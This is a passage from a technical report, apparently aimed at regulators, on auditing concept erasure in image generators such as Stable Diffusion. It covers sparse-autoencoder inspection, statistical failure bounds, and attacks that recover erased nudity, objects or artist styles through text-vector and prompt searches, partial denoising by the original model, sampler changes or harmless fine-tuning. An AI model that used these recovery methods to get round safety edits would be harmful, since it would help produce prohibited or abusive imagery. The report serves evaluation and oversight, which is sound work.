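$$\mathrm{FO}=\frac{(1-r_c)+r_{\neg c}}{2}$$

where $r_c$ is the share of the 20 most active features on prompts about the concept that are still among the top 20 after the edit, and $r_{\neg c}$ is the same share for unrelated prompts. If 2 of the 20 survive for nudity and 18 of the 20 for everything else, the score is $(0.9+0.9)/2=0.9$. The Feature Activation Correlation score has the same form, but it replaces the two shares with the similarity between the average activations of all features before and after. Concept Acupuncturist averaged 0.90 and 0.96 on the two measures. UCE, a closed-form edit, averaged 0.57 and 0.53.

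A regulator should be careful with both numbers. An edit that changed nothing ($r_c=r_{\neg c}=1$) would score 0.5, and so would an edit that scrambled every feature ($r_c=r_{\neg c}=0$). The two parts are therefore more informative separately than as an average. Xiahou and colleagues acknowledge that the measures may favour methods built on sparse autoencoders, and for their own edit they trained the block to change features in the same dictionary they then used for scoring.

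High scores also did not reliably indicate better removal. ConceptPrune had an average overlap score of only 0.58, yet adversarial prompts for nudity succeeded against it 2.8% of the time, compared with 8.6% for Concept Acupuncturist. ESD scored 0.93 and 0.97 on parachutes but produced distorted, abstract pictures. If a provider submits such scores, an inspector should recalculate them with a dictionary that was not used in the edit.

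### Why a missing feature proves little

Suppose a feature is active whenever a model draws naked bodies and inactive otherwise. If adding the feature's direction to the model's activations makes nudity appear in pictures that would otherwise have none, and adding a random direction of the same size does not, that is good evidence that the model represents nudity and uses that representation to draw. The label could still be slightly wrong, since the feature might represent bare skin in general, but testing more pictures can settle that.

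Failing to find such a feature is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept, because the dictionary can only contain what its training data prompted the network to represent. Cywiński and Deja added the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman" to 30,000 ordinary captions so that their autoencoder could learn features for nudity. Tian and colleagues added 10,000 captions that a filter had rated as likely to be sexual. An inspector who trained a dictionary on ordinary captions alone might find no nudity feature in the same models.

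A small dictionary can similarly miss rare concepts, because training favours features that reduce the average error. If a concept affects one activation vector in 100,000, an autoencoder could fail completely on those vectors and its average error would barely change. A good overall reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that the dictionary covers rare concepts.

The dictionary may also split a concept across several features. Xiahou and colleagues found that suppressing a single feature, number 4913 in one block, could remove nudity from a picture, but suppressing any one of the five most active features for churches was not enough to remove a church. Cywiński and Deja could identify the object in a picture well at most steps from the 40 highest-scoring features, but 40 features picked at random also did far better than guessing. Much of the information about an object is evidently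 in features that nobody would label with its name.

An inspector can miss a concept that the model builds by combining two innocent ones. If the direction $(1, 0)$ in the earlier example stands for "bicycle" and $(0, 1)$ for "glass", a dictionary with only those two features, both allowed to be active, rewrites $(3.1,\ 3.9)$ as 3.1 parts bicycle and 3.9 parts glass. The reconstruction is perfect and the model is drawing a glass bicycle, but an inspector searching for a glass-bicycle feature would find nothing. In the experiment with the pig and the bunny, adding features from one animal to a picture of the other produced a blend with visible traits of both, which shows that real networks can combine features in this way.

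The same reasoning applies to a prohibited combination whose parts are lawful separately. A model may be able to produce the combination without having a dedicated feature for it, and a model with features for both parts may draw each one well but merge them badly. An inspector can test a harmless combination, such as a glass bicycle, by activating both features and looking at the picture, but with child abuse imagery that last step may be a crime.

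### Whether separately trained dictionaries agree

Two inspectors who train autoencoders on the same model may end up with different lists of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on language models by keeping the model and data the same and changing only the autoencoders' random starting values. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, different runs shared only 30% of their features. TopK autoencoders, the type used in the image experiments above, depended more on the starting values than an older design did.

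Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model, and counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features fell into two groups, a larger one that recurred in nearly every run and a smaller one that recurred in almost none. The 75% figure is hard to compare with the 30% because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules were different.

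The recurring features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word. The unstable features were active at 0.18% of positions, compared with 0.44% for the recurring ones. As a group, though, the unstable features covered much the same directions in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the dictionaries often divided the same region of the activations in different ways. If image generators behave similarly, inspectors should expect features for rare concepts to be the least likely to recur across runs.

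Disagreement between dictionaries does little to weaken a positive finding. If altering a feature reliably puts a bicycle in the picture, that result stands whether or not another dictionary contains the feature. Disagreement does weaken a negative finding, and training more dictionaries only partly helps. If a concept has its own feature in 30% of runs, a single dictionary will lack it 70% of the time, but ten independent dictionaries will all lack it only $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%, of the time. This calculation assumes that the gaps are random, but ten dictionaries trained on pictures that never involve the concept could all lack a feature for it.

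### Reading a model after erasure

An inspector who has the model from before an edit can avoid part of this problem. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, trained autoencoders only on the original model, which could still draw the concept, and then used the same dictionaries to read the edited model. They compared prompts that were identical except for one word, such as "cat" and "dog", and ranked features by

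$$V=A\,(1-R)$$

where $A$ measures how strongly and consistently a feature distinguished the two prompts in the original model, and $R$, between 0 and 1, is the share of that difference that survived the edit. Suppose a feature's activation was on average 2.0 higher for cats than for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that $A=4$. If the difference is 0.2 after the edit, $R$ is 0.1 and $V$ is 3.6. A high value picks out features that used to respond to cats and have since gone quiet.

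The researchers then ran the edited model on new scenes and added the original model's responses for a few dozen of these features, without changing the weights or the prompt. As a control, they assigned the same values to other features chosen at random. They tested six erasure methods and 13 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For four of the methods, a detector found a bicycle in every test picture made using the chosen features and in none made using the random ones. Nudity returned in 48% to 77% of pictures, depending on the method, and in at most 6% with the control. Van Gogh's style returned in no more than 15% of pictures, and Monet's in none.

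The bicycles and the nudity show that these edited models can still respond to a signal for the erased concept, but they do not prove that the models had kept the concept, because the added signal came from the original model. Shi and colleagues accept that the network may have built the object partly from that signal. Some of the pictures the detector counted contained only textures or parts of the object. The figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried two ways of choosing layers and used the better result for each combination of concept and method.

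The Monet result shows how little a failed search can establish. The edits may have destroyed the style, or the researchers may have added the wrong features or added them too weakly. The detector may also have contributed to the failure, since it recognised Monet's style in only 47% of the original model's pictures.

### Testing the inspector on planted concepts

These objections apply to a search whose success rate is unknown, so an inspector can answer them by measuring how often the search finds concepts known to be in the model. The inspector would invent a harmless object, such as a toy with an unusual shape, train a copy of the generator on pictures of it, and confirm that the copy can draw it. A colleague would then search both the trained copy and an untouched copy without knowing which is which. If the colleague found all 60 of 60 planted toys, a true miss rate of one in 20 would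 be hard to believe, because a search with that miss rate would find all 60 only 4.6% of the time ($0.95^{60}$). The inspector would use the results from the untouched copies to measure how often the search raises a false alarm.

Such a trial suits a targeted probe better than a general dictionary. A probe fitted to labelled pictures can draw on all the activations, so it doesn't matter how many features a dictionary would have split the concept into. Cassano and colleagues cite a benchmark on language models in which methods trained with labels beat ordinary sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts. Planting also allows a comparison that the erasure experiment lacked. An inspector could add the toy's features to a model that had never learned the toy, and see how much of the toy the network produces from the added signal alone.

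The measured success rate would apply only to concepts that resemble the planted ones. A toy learned from a few hundred pictures at the end of training may be easier to find than something the model learned gradually from millions. Combinations need a separate trial. The inspector plants a toy and a surface pattern separately, and the colleague predicts whether the model can draw the toy with that pattern.

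## Experiments on models said to have had a concept erased

A provider that has erased a concept names what it removed and usually still has the original model, so an inspector can run the same test on both versions. Lu and colleagues did this for seven ways of editing Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased ten objects, such as a golf ball, a church and a parachute, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol, one at a time. They then tried to recover each one in several independent ways.

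### Avoiding a concept and destroying it

When a model edited to erase the concept "dog" produces a coherent picture without a dog, the picture can't show whether the edit destroyed the model's knowledge of dogs or only steered it away from drawing them. Lu and colleagues point out that a diffusion model produces a coherent picture even from a nonsense string such as "asdf hjasfk", so a model that had lost the concept could produce one too.

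An edit that makes a model avoid a concept should produce varied replacement pictures, because the prompt loses its influence and the pictures drift towards what the model draws with no prompt. An edit that destroys the concept should often produce the same substitute each time, because the prompt still steers the model towards the concept, but the model can no longer draw it and produces something similar. To test this, Lu and colleagues generated 25 pictures per concept at increasing edit strengths. Gradient ascent and the task vector tended to settle on one substitute, while ESD's substitutes varied more. The researchers accept that an avoiding model can also settle on one substitute, so this pattern suggests destruction but does not prove it.

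Attempts to recover the erased object give more direct evidence. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised that object. The last column instead shows the percentage for other objects that the edit should not have affected.

| Edit | Direct request | Search for a text vector | Search for a prompt | Original model draws first 5 of 50 steps | Original model draws first 10 of 50 steps | Other objects |
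|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD, wider edit | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

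After UCE, the closed-form edit, the classifier recognised the object in 4.4% of pictures generated from direct requests. The figure rose to 71.2% after a search for a text vector that would bring the object back, not far below the 78.0% for the unedited model. A provider that quoted the 4.4% would accurately describe how the model responds to ordinary prompts but greatly understate its ability to generate the object.

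STEREO's erasure seemed to hold through more of the tests. The method alternates between searching for attacks and training the model to resist them, and its models never produced the object on request and mostly withstood both searches. But when the original model ran the first ten of 50 steps and the STEREO model completed the rest, the object appeared in 21.2% of pictures. A possible reason, according to *VisualErase* (2026), is that erasure methods designed to withstand attack, including STEREO and RECE, still build their defences around prompts and text vectors, while some newer attacks use no text.

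The 71.2% figure should also be treated with some caution. Researchers originally developed this kind of vector search to make a generator draw something new from a few example pictures, without changing its weights. A vector that produces a golf ball might work partly by supplying a description of one to a network that can draw white spheres and dimples. A search for an actual prompt can pass much less information to the network, but it still succeeded against UCE 26.8% of the time.

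An erased concept can sometimes be recovered without any search, by changing the sampler, the program that carries out the denoising steps. Some samplers add fresh random noise during denoising. With the usual sampler, which adds none, the edited models produced the erased concept close to 0% of the time. With a common sampler that adds noise, the cross-attention version of ESD produced it in 20.4% of pictures. Lu and colleagues raised this to 30.7% by adding more noise than usual, making 24 pictures per prompt and keeping the one that best matched the concept. Keeping the best of 24 would raise any model's score, but ordinary users do choose different samplers, so a provider's test report should name the one it used.

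The test in which the edited model fills a gap in a finished picture was less informative. The gap covered about 19% of the picture and the classifier saw the whole picture, so it could often recognise the object from the part that the original model had drawn. It recognised the object in 61.7% to 69.1% of pictures for all seven edits, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model. Individual pictures were more informative. Task-vector models, which had resisted both searches fairly well, filled the gap in Van Gogh's *Starry Night* recognisably.

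### What erasure costs elsewhere

The edits that were hardest to reverse also did the most damage to other pictures. The table's last column has no figure for the unedited model, but the 78.0% for that model's own pictures of the same objects is a reasonable baseline. UCE scored about 3 percentage points below it, and STEREO and gradient ascent each scored about 25 points below it.

General damage can make an erasure look more thorough than it is, because a model that draws everything badly will also draw the erased object badly. But such damage can't explain most of the result for gradient ascent, which reduced recognition of other objects by about a third and kept recognition of the erased object at 0.6% even after a vector search.

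*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) attributes such side effects to structure that concepts share. Artists have colours and brushstrokes in common, for example, and every face draws on the same general representation of faces. An edit strong enough to remove Van Gogh under every test might also remove Edvard Munch, and Lu and colleagues note that even the ideal outcome is unclear in such a case. A provider that erases nudity must make a similar choice about the medical and artistic pictures that the EU ban permits.

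### The representation-level audit and its two scores

*Unlearning or Concealment?* (Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test in which the edited model finishes a picture that the original model started. The share of denoising steps that the original model carries out is $\psi$. With $\psi=0.25$ and 100 steps, the original model does the first 25 and the edited model the other 75.

The test was run on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four erasure methods. In the examples shown, nudity returned in a model edited with ESD after the original model had done less than a tenth of the denoising ($\psi=0.089$). Van Gogh's style returned in another ESD model at $\psi=0.25$, and a model edited with SDD produced no nudity. These are single examples and don't establish how often each concept returns.

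Sharma and colleagues also prove that some value of $\psi$ between 0 and 1 will bring the concept back with high probability. This is true of almost any competent denoiser, including one that never learned the concept, because the picture is nearly finished at $\psi=0.99$. It would be more useful to know how small $\psi$ can be and still bring the concept back.

They propose two scores for the completed pictures. For the Concept Confidence Score (CCS), they train a small classifier to distinguish the original model's pictures for a prompt from the edited model's. They then average the probability that each completed picture $p_i$ belongs with the original model's:

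$$\mathrm{CCS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(\text{original}\mid p_i)$$

The Concept Retrieval Score (CRS) compares each completed picture with a picture $u_i$ that the edited model made by itself:

$$\mathrm{CRS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\big(\cos(f(p_i),f(u_i))\big)$$

Here $f$ turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. A high CCS suggests that the concept came back, while a high CRS suggests that it didn't, because the completed pictures resemble harmless ones from the edited model.

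Sharma and colleagues also define a mirrored version of each score, but their discussion of the results is inconsistent with their definitions. The mirrored CCS averages $1-P$, so it should be high after a successful erasure, but they treat a value of 0.80 for nudity as a sign that the concept persisted. They credit SDD with effective removal because its CRS was only 0.01 to 0.03, although a low CRS should indicate that removal was ineffective. Anyone relying on their tables would first have to establish whether high or low values of each score indicate successful erasure.

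Deng and colleagues use the same two scores and, in line with the original definitions, interpret a high CRS and a low CCS as indicating erasure. But their description of CRS contradicts its original definition. They describe it as the similarity between the completed picture and a reference picture of the concept, which would make a high score a sign that the concept had survived.

The reported CRS values also don't fit the formula above. The arctangent of 1 is $\pi/4$, so the formula can't exceed 0.5, and its mirrored version can't fall below 0.5. Deng and colleagues report scores from 0.11 to 0.85, so they must have calculated something else. Their CCS results agree with their attack results, which suggests that the mistake is in the description of CRS and not in the conclusion. An inspector should still check the code before using CRS. CCS is safer, although it doesn't detect only the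 concept. A completed picture gets its composition from the original model, and the classifier may respond to that composition even when the object is missing.

The two groups also ran the test differently. Sharma and colleagues gave the edited model the prompt for the erased concept, so some of the recovery could have come through the text. Deng and colleagues used an empty prompt, which better isolates the image side of the network. Their $\psi$ of 0.6 is, by their description, the share of the process left to the edited model, so it corresponds to about 0.4 under the original definition.

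### Eight methods under the audit

Deng and colleagues applied the audit to eight erasure methods, including ESD, UCE, RECE and STEREO. In the main experiment, they erased ten objects from SDXL at the same time. A classifier recognised the objects in 87.2% of the unedited model's pictures, and still recognised them in 64.3% to 77.8% after six of the methods were applied. UCE and RECE reduced this to 0%, but only because the edited models no longer made usable pictures.

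Direct requests were enough to reject these erasure claims, without any internal test. The audit led to the same conclusion, with a CCS between 0.62 and 0.85 for the six working models. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the model erased with STEREO produced no erased objects on request, but here the objects were recognisable in 72.2% of pictures. The later experiment used a larger model and erased ten objects together instead of one, and the existing methods got worse as the number of erased concepts rose from five to 20. A provider that has erased a long list of names or objects therefore can't rely on published results for erasing a single one.

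For nudity, the researchers ran the same 4,703 prompts as Cywiński and Deja and also counted exposed body parts. The detector found 694 in the unedited model's pictures and between 236 and 491 in those from each of the eight edited models. Three adversarial tests brought nudity back in 64.7% to 89.4% of attempts, and the CCS ranged from 0.65 to 0.87.

The style experiments tested edits meant to erase five painters' styles. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a description, gave the unedited model's pictures 31.5 for matching the painter's style. After the eight edits, the scores were between 29.4 and 30.8, so the edits had barely changed the pictures. The CCS ranged from 0.60 to 0.83.

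The case for inspecting a model's internal representations is stronger when an edit passes the ordinary tests. Deng and colleagues, for example, erased only the concept of a golf ball from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Erasure methods designed to withstand attack blocked adversarial prompts, but the audit still recovered the golf ball's visual features.

They attribute the problem to edits that act mainly on the connection between text and picture. Their own method, AVCE, also edits self-attention. It starts by searching for text vectors that would revive the concept, so that it can edit the connection at its weakest point. It then finds the pattern of activations at the positions where the concept appears in the picture, and shrinks the self-attention weights along that pattern:

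$$W^{\star}=W\,(I+\kappa\Sigma)^{-1}$$

$W$ is the old weight matrix, $I$ is the identity matrix, $\kappa$ sets the strength of the edit, and $\Sigma$ records the directions that belong to the erased concepts. With one concept, a direction of length 1 and $\kappa=1$, the edit halves the effect of an activation's component along that direction, so an activation with 3 units along it and 4 units perpendicular to it has the same effect as one with 1.5 and 4 had before. Any other concept that uses the same direction also loses half of its component along it. A final round of training reduces what the two edits leave behind.

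AVCE reduced recognition of the ten objects to 8.2% and the count of exposed body parts to 77. Its CCS was 0.18 for objects, 0.21 for nudity and 0.15 for style, and its general picture quality was similar to that of the other working edits. Adversarial prompts still produced nudity in 11.8% to 14.6% of attempts. AVCE's training also includes terms modelled on the audit, so a good audit score is weaker evidence of erasure for AVCE than for another method. Deng and colleagues did not test whether further training could bring the concepts back.

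### Stored concept or general skill

A model without the concept can still complete a half-finished picture of it if the model is generally good at removing noise, so the audit needs a control that shows how such a model would perform.

Sharma and colleagues ran one such control. They trained two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on pictures of flowers, leaving the desert rose out of one copy's training set. That copy could complete a desert rose when the original model had supplied more than about 55% of the steps, but produced rather abstract pictures when it had supplied fewer. General image-generating ability may therefore be enough to complete a picture that is more than half finished.

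Nudity returned at 0.089 and the Van Gogh style at 0.25, both well below that threshold, which is evidence that the concepts were still stored. But the threshold comes from a single flower, and the control was weaker than it sounds, because Stable Diffusion's original training data may well have included desert roses. A model that can draw clothed people may also need much less help to complete a nude body than an unfamiliar flower. The uncertainty about $\psi$ in Deng and colleagues' audit also matters here, because the threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

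A better control would be a model trained from the start without the concept and otherwise identical. If $C$ is the share of half-finished pictures that a model completes with the concept in them, an inspector could calculate how much of the ability specific to the concept survived the edit:

$$R=\frac{C_{\text{edited}}-C_{\text{never}}}{C_{\text{original}}-C_{\text{never}}}$$

Lu and colleagues tested UCE with ten of 50 steps supplied. The edited model completed 62.1% of the pictures, and the original completed 78.0%. If a model that never learned the objects completed 10%, $R$ would be $52.1/68=0.77$. If it completed 55%, $R$ would be $7.1/23=0.31$. The same audit result could therefore mean that about three quarters of the ability survived, or less than a third.

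The control would also show whether an edit had done more than remove the concept. If an edited model completed fewer pictures than a model that never learned the concept, the edit would have trained the network to avoid the concept even when the picture already suggests it. This avoidance would be in the image layers instead of the text layers. It might be a good safeguard, but a user might be able to reverse it by retraining the model.

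Training a large generator from scratch without one concept would be very expensive. A cheaper control uses the planted toy described in the previous section. The inspector teaches a copy of the model to draw an invented toy, erases the toy with the provider's method, and compares that copy with an untouched one. As with the earlier trial, the findings may not carry over to concepts that the model learned throughout its training.

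### Concepts that return after harmless training

Some erased concepts come back even though nobody is trying to recover them. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call this concept resurgence in *Unstable Unlearning*. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, then trained the edited models further on randomly chosen pictures of the same general kind, as a developer might to improve a product. They erased 100 celebrities and trained on pictures of other celebrities in one experiment, and erased automobiles, ships and birds and trained on pictures of other objects in another. The table shows the percentage of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures in which classifiers recognised the erased celebrities and objects.

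| Edit | Celebrities, before further training | Celebrities, after | Objects, before further training | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 |
| SHS | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The celebrity results are better evidence of a stored concept than a completed picture is, because the test gives the model almost no information about the person. The new training pictures excluded the erased celebrities, and the prompt contained only a name. The model could not have learned Jennifer Aniston's face from portraits of other people, so when it produced her face again, the information must have remained in its weights after the erasure. The object results are less conclusive, since pictures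 of one vehicle may help a model draw another.

UCE hardly changed under further training, although it was the easiest of Lu and colleagues' seven edits to defeat with a vector search. An edit can also be stable because it achieved little to begin with. When the researchers used UCE to erase self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, a classifier still flagged 64.9% of the pictures before further training and 67.0% afterwards.

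Suriyakumar and colleagues explain resurgence with a simplified, linear model of diffusion. Erasure and later training each move the weights in a set of directions. If the two sets overlap at all, some of the concept returns. Even a small overlap can have a large effect, because in some directions the weights can move a long way while barely changing the training error. Celebrities' faces share much of their structure, so training on some of them is likely to move the weights in directions that overlap with those used to erase others.

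An erased concept can even return when the prompt is for something else. After further training, one model from which the researchers had erased automobiles produced an automobile when prompted for an airplane. ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD all had this fault in at least one of the object experiments. *The Illusion of Unlearning*, by a second group (George, Dasaraju and colleagues, 2025), also reports that erased concepts revive when a model undergoes further training, even with general or unrelated prompts.

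An inspection of an erased model applies only to the weights the inspector tested. A shop that downloads the model and trains it on portraits for its catalogue could unknowingly restore an erased face, so the retrained model would need a new test before the shop offered it to the public. A regulator could also ask the original provider to run a standard course of harmless training and report test results from before and after.

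### Working out what a provider erased

An inspector may also want to check that the provider made the edit at all. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) presents TRACER, a method that identifies erased concepts by comparing an edited model's weights with those of the original. It requires no advance knowledge of which concepts were erased or how many.

The idea is easiest to see with one matrix that receives text. Let $\Delta W$ be the edited matrix minus the original and $c$ the text vector of a word. The edit changes the matrix's response to that word by $\Delta W c$, and the size of the change is

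$$\lVert\Delta W c\rVert^2=c^{T}\,(\Delta W^{T}\Delta W)\,c$$

The product in brackets is called a Gram matrix. Suppose the vector for "golf ball" is $(1,0)$, the vector for "tree" is $(0,1)$, and the edit multiplies the two entries by $-2$ and $0.1$. The squared change is then 4 for "golf ball" and 0.01 for "tree", which suggests that "golf ball" was the erased concept.

In a real model, the weight differences belong to several representation spaces, so an inspector can't simply add them together. TRACER uses a small set of probe words to identify which differences are compatible, adjusts their strength so that a few strong signals don't dominate, and combines each compatible group into what the researchers call an erasure footprint. To find several concepts at once, it measures how much of the footprint a set of candidate concepts can explain together. If "golf ball" and "church" explained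 nearly all of it, there would be little reason to suspect that a third concept had been erased.

The researchers treat this as a vulnerability, because an adversary could learn what a provider wanted to remove. A regulator could use the same information to check what a provider says it removed. If a company said it had erased 200 named people and the footprint matched only 150, the regulator could ask about the other 50. The method requires the original weights, which the provider of a closed model would have to hand over.

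An inspector can use a footprint to confirm that somebody made an edit aimed at a concept, but not that the edit works. UCE directly rewrites the response to the erased word, so it should leave a clear footprint, but a vector search still recovered the erased objects in 71.2% of pictures. Any later training adds to the difference between the two files, so the inspector should also ask for the weights saved immediately after the edit.

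## Statistical bounds and mathematical limits

The experiments described so far show how models handled the inputs researchers tried. A regulator may want a guarantee that also covers untried inputs, such as an upper limit on how often a safeguard fails. Statistical methods can provide such a guarantee if the untried inputs resemble the tested ones, but attackers look for inputs that differ from those tested.

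### What a clean sample guarantees

Suppose an inspector draws 300 prompts at random from the requests people send to an image service, and none of them produces a prohibited picture. The failure rate could still be above zero. If each request fails with probability $\pi$, the chance that $n$ independent requests all pass is $(1-\pi)^n$. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, find the highest plausible rate, $\pi_u$, by setting this chance equal to $\alpha$, the risk of error that the tester accepts:

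$$(1-\pi_u)^n=\alpha,\qquad \pi_u=1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

With 300 clean trials and $\alpha=0.05$, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 0.99%, because a clean run of 300 would happen less than 5% of the time if the rate were any higher. A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts the 95% limit at $3/n$. Carter and Woolson wrote about small medical trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule as a regulatory requirement for drugs when a particular side effect has not appeared in a trial.

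Setting an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A limit of one in a million takes about three million. A single failure in $n$ trials raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. If the detector misses half of all prohibited pictures, 300 apparently clean results support a limit of only 2%, instead of 1%.

On a large service, even a low failure rate can let through many harmful pictures. OpenAI's tools produce 4 billion pictures a week. If one request in 10,000 sought a sexual picture of a real person and 1% of those requests got past the safeguards, the tools would produce 4,000 such pictures a week.

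*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) names importance sampling and extrapolation as the usual ways to estimate rare failures without running millions of trials. In importance sampling, the tester deliberately makes dangerous inputs more common than they are in real use, then corrects for the difference. If suggestive prompts are 1,000 times as common in the test as in real use, each failure on such a prompt counts as a thousandth of a failure. Extrapolation fits a curve to the riskiest results in a test and extends it to rates too low to observe. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents such forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set, but only where users keep sending the same kinds of query.

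Aviation sets a much stricter standard. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, note that a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours of operation. Demonstrating that by failure-free trials alone would take about three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years. Engineers can instead check conventional software systematically against its requirements. Exact proofs exist for very small neural networks, but Levy and Perl report that the calculations become intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. They propose that an authority set an acceptable failure rate and a range of inputs, and that a statistical test then check whether a system complies. They found no major AI framework that sets such a rate. Their tests treat failures as random accidents and do not cover deliberate attacks.

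### Attack success and search effort

The clean-sample calculation works only if the trials are independent and future inputs come from the same population as the tested ones. An attacker violates both conditions. After a near miss, the attacker adjusts the prompt and tries again, so each attempt depends on the previous one. The attacker also moves towards unusual inputs that a random sample of ordinary requests would almost never include.

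Repeated attempts raise the odds of success even without a clever search. If every attempt has a 1% chance, the probability of at least one success in 300 attempts is $1-0.99^{300}$, or 95%. In practice, some requests are harder than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this by giving each request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. The share of requests that have never succeeded after $N$ attempts is then

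$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N=\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,\frac{\Gamma(b+N)}{\Gamma(a+b+N)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial, and the approximation holds for large $N$. With $a=1$ and $b=99$, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average, and the exact formula simplifies to $99/(99+N)$. After 300 attempts, 75% of requests have succeeded at least once. This is below 95% because some requests are almost hopeless, but it is still far above 1%.

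Mansi and colleagues tested targeted searches for ways around safeguards against sexual content in SD-Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion. They used three attack methods with limits of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 queries, and repeated each search with five random seeds. With 100 queries, the average success rate was 0% against all three safeguards. With 10,000, it was 8% against ESD, 60% against a run-time method called TraSCE, and 65% against UCE. Some runs against TraSCE and UCE reached 80%.

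An inspector who wrongly treated the first 100 queries as independent clean trials would have put UCE's failure rate at no more than 3%. Success rates were still rising at 10,000 queries, and differences between seeds grew with longer searches, so the results don't show where the rates would level off.

### Certifying a neighbourhood of prompts

Mansi and colleagues propose a certificate that does not depend on how long somebody searched. It covers a defined neighbourhood around the text vector, or embedding, of a prompt that asks for the concept:

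$$S_r(c)=\{x_c+U_c\,s:\ \lVert s\rVert\le r\}$$

Here $x_c$ is the prompt's embedding, $U_c$ contains directions related to the concept, $s$ is how far to move along them, and $r$ is the greatest distance allowed. The researchers used only one direction, so each neighbourhood is a short line through an embedding. They found the direction with a linear probe that separates prompts about the concept from unrelated ones. They had first tried a sparse autoencoder, but passing embeddings through it distorted the pictures even when the researchers changed no features.

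To test an edit meant to remove violence, the program starts with the embedding of a violent prompt and moves it a random distance along the direction. This step, called steering, is meant to bring the embedding close to the point where a text classifier would stop recognising violence. If the text classifier still finds violence in the new embedding, the edited model generates a picture from it with fresh noise, and an image classifier checks the picture. If the text classifier finds no violence, the trial counts as a possible leak as a precaution.

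Let $p_{\text{text}}$ be the true share of trials in which steering loses the concept, and $p_{\text{image}}$ the true share of the remaining trials in which the picture shows it. The residual leakage, $p_{\text{total}}$, is then at most $p_{\text{text}}+p_{\text{image}}$. The researchers can only estimate these shares, because the sample is finite and both classifiers make mistakes. They therefore add the classifiers' measured error rates, $\hat e_{\text{text}}$ and $\hat e_{\text{image}}$, and a margin $m$ for chance:

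$$\Pr\big(p_{\text{total}}\le \hat p_{\text{text}}+\hat p_{\text{image}}+\hat e_{\text{text}}+\hat e_{\text{image}}+m\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The hats mark measured values, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong. The margin $m$ is the sum of four smaller margins, one for each measured value. These come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent results is likely to be from the true value. A margin $m_i$ with risk $\delta_i$ requires $\ln(1/\delta_i)/(2m_i^2)$ trials. A margin of 0.5 percentage points with a risk of 0.1% requires about 138,156 trials, which is feasible for text-only steps. For the steps that need pictures, the researchers accepted a margin of 1.5 points and a risk of 0.4%, which requires about 12,270 trials.

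One worked example bounds the leakage of violence in SDXL-Turbo before any erasure. Steering lost the concept in 26.8% of trials, and 15.8% of the pictures showed violence. The classifiers' error rates were 13.4% and 13.7%, and the margins came to 4 points. These figures add up to an upper limit of 73.7% on leakage in this neighbourhood, with 99% confidence. Even if steering had never lost the concept and no picture had shown violence, the classifier errors and margins would have kept the limit at 31.1%. Certifying a rate of one in a million this way would also require classifier error rates below one in a million.

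The main experiments covered six erasure methods, two models and 23 concepts. On average, the certified limits were 16.2 percentage points higher than the success rates of standard attacks. The largest gap was for celebrities erased from SD-Turbo with SSD, a method that weakens the weights most important to a concept. In that case, the average limit was 65.2%, while the attacks succeeded 7.4% to 13.3% of the time. Mansi and colleagues interpret such gaps as risk that the attacks missed. This may be partly true, but the limit also includes classifier errors, so the actual leakage could be much lower than 65.2%.

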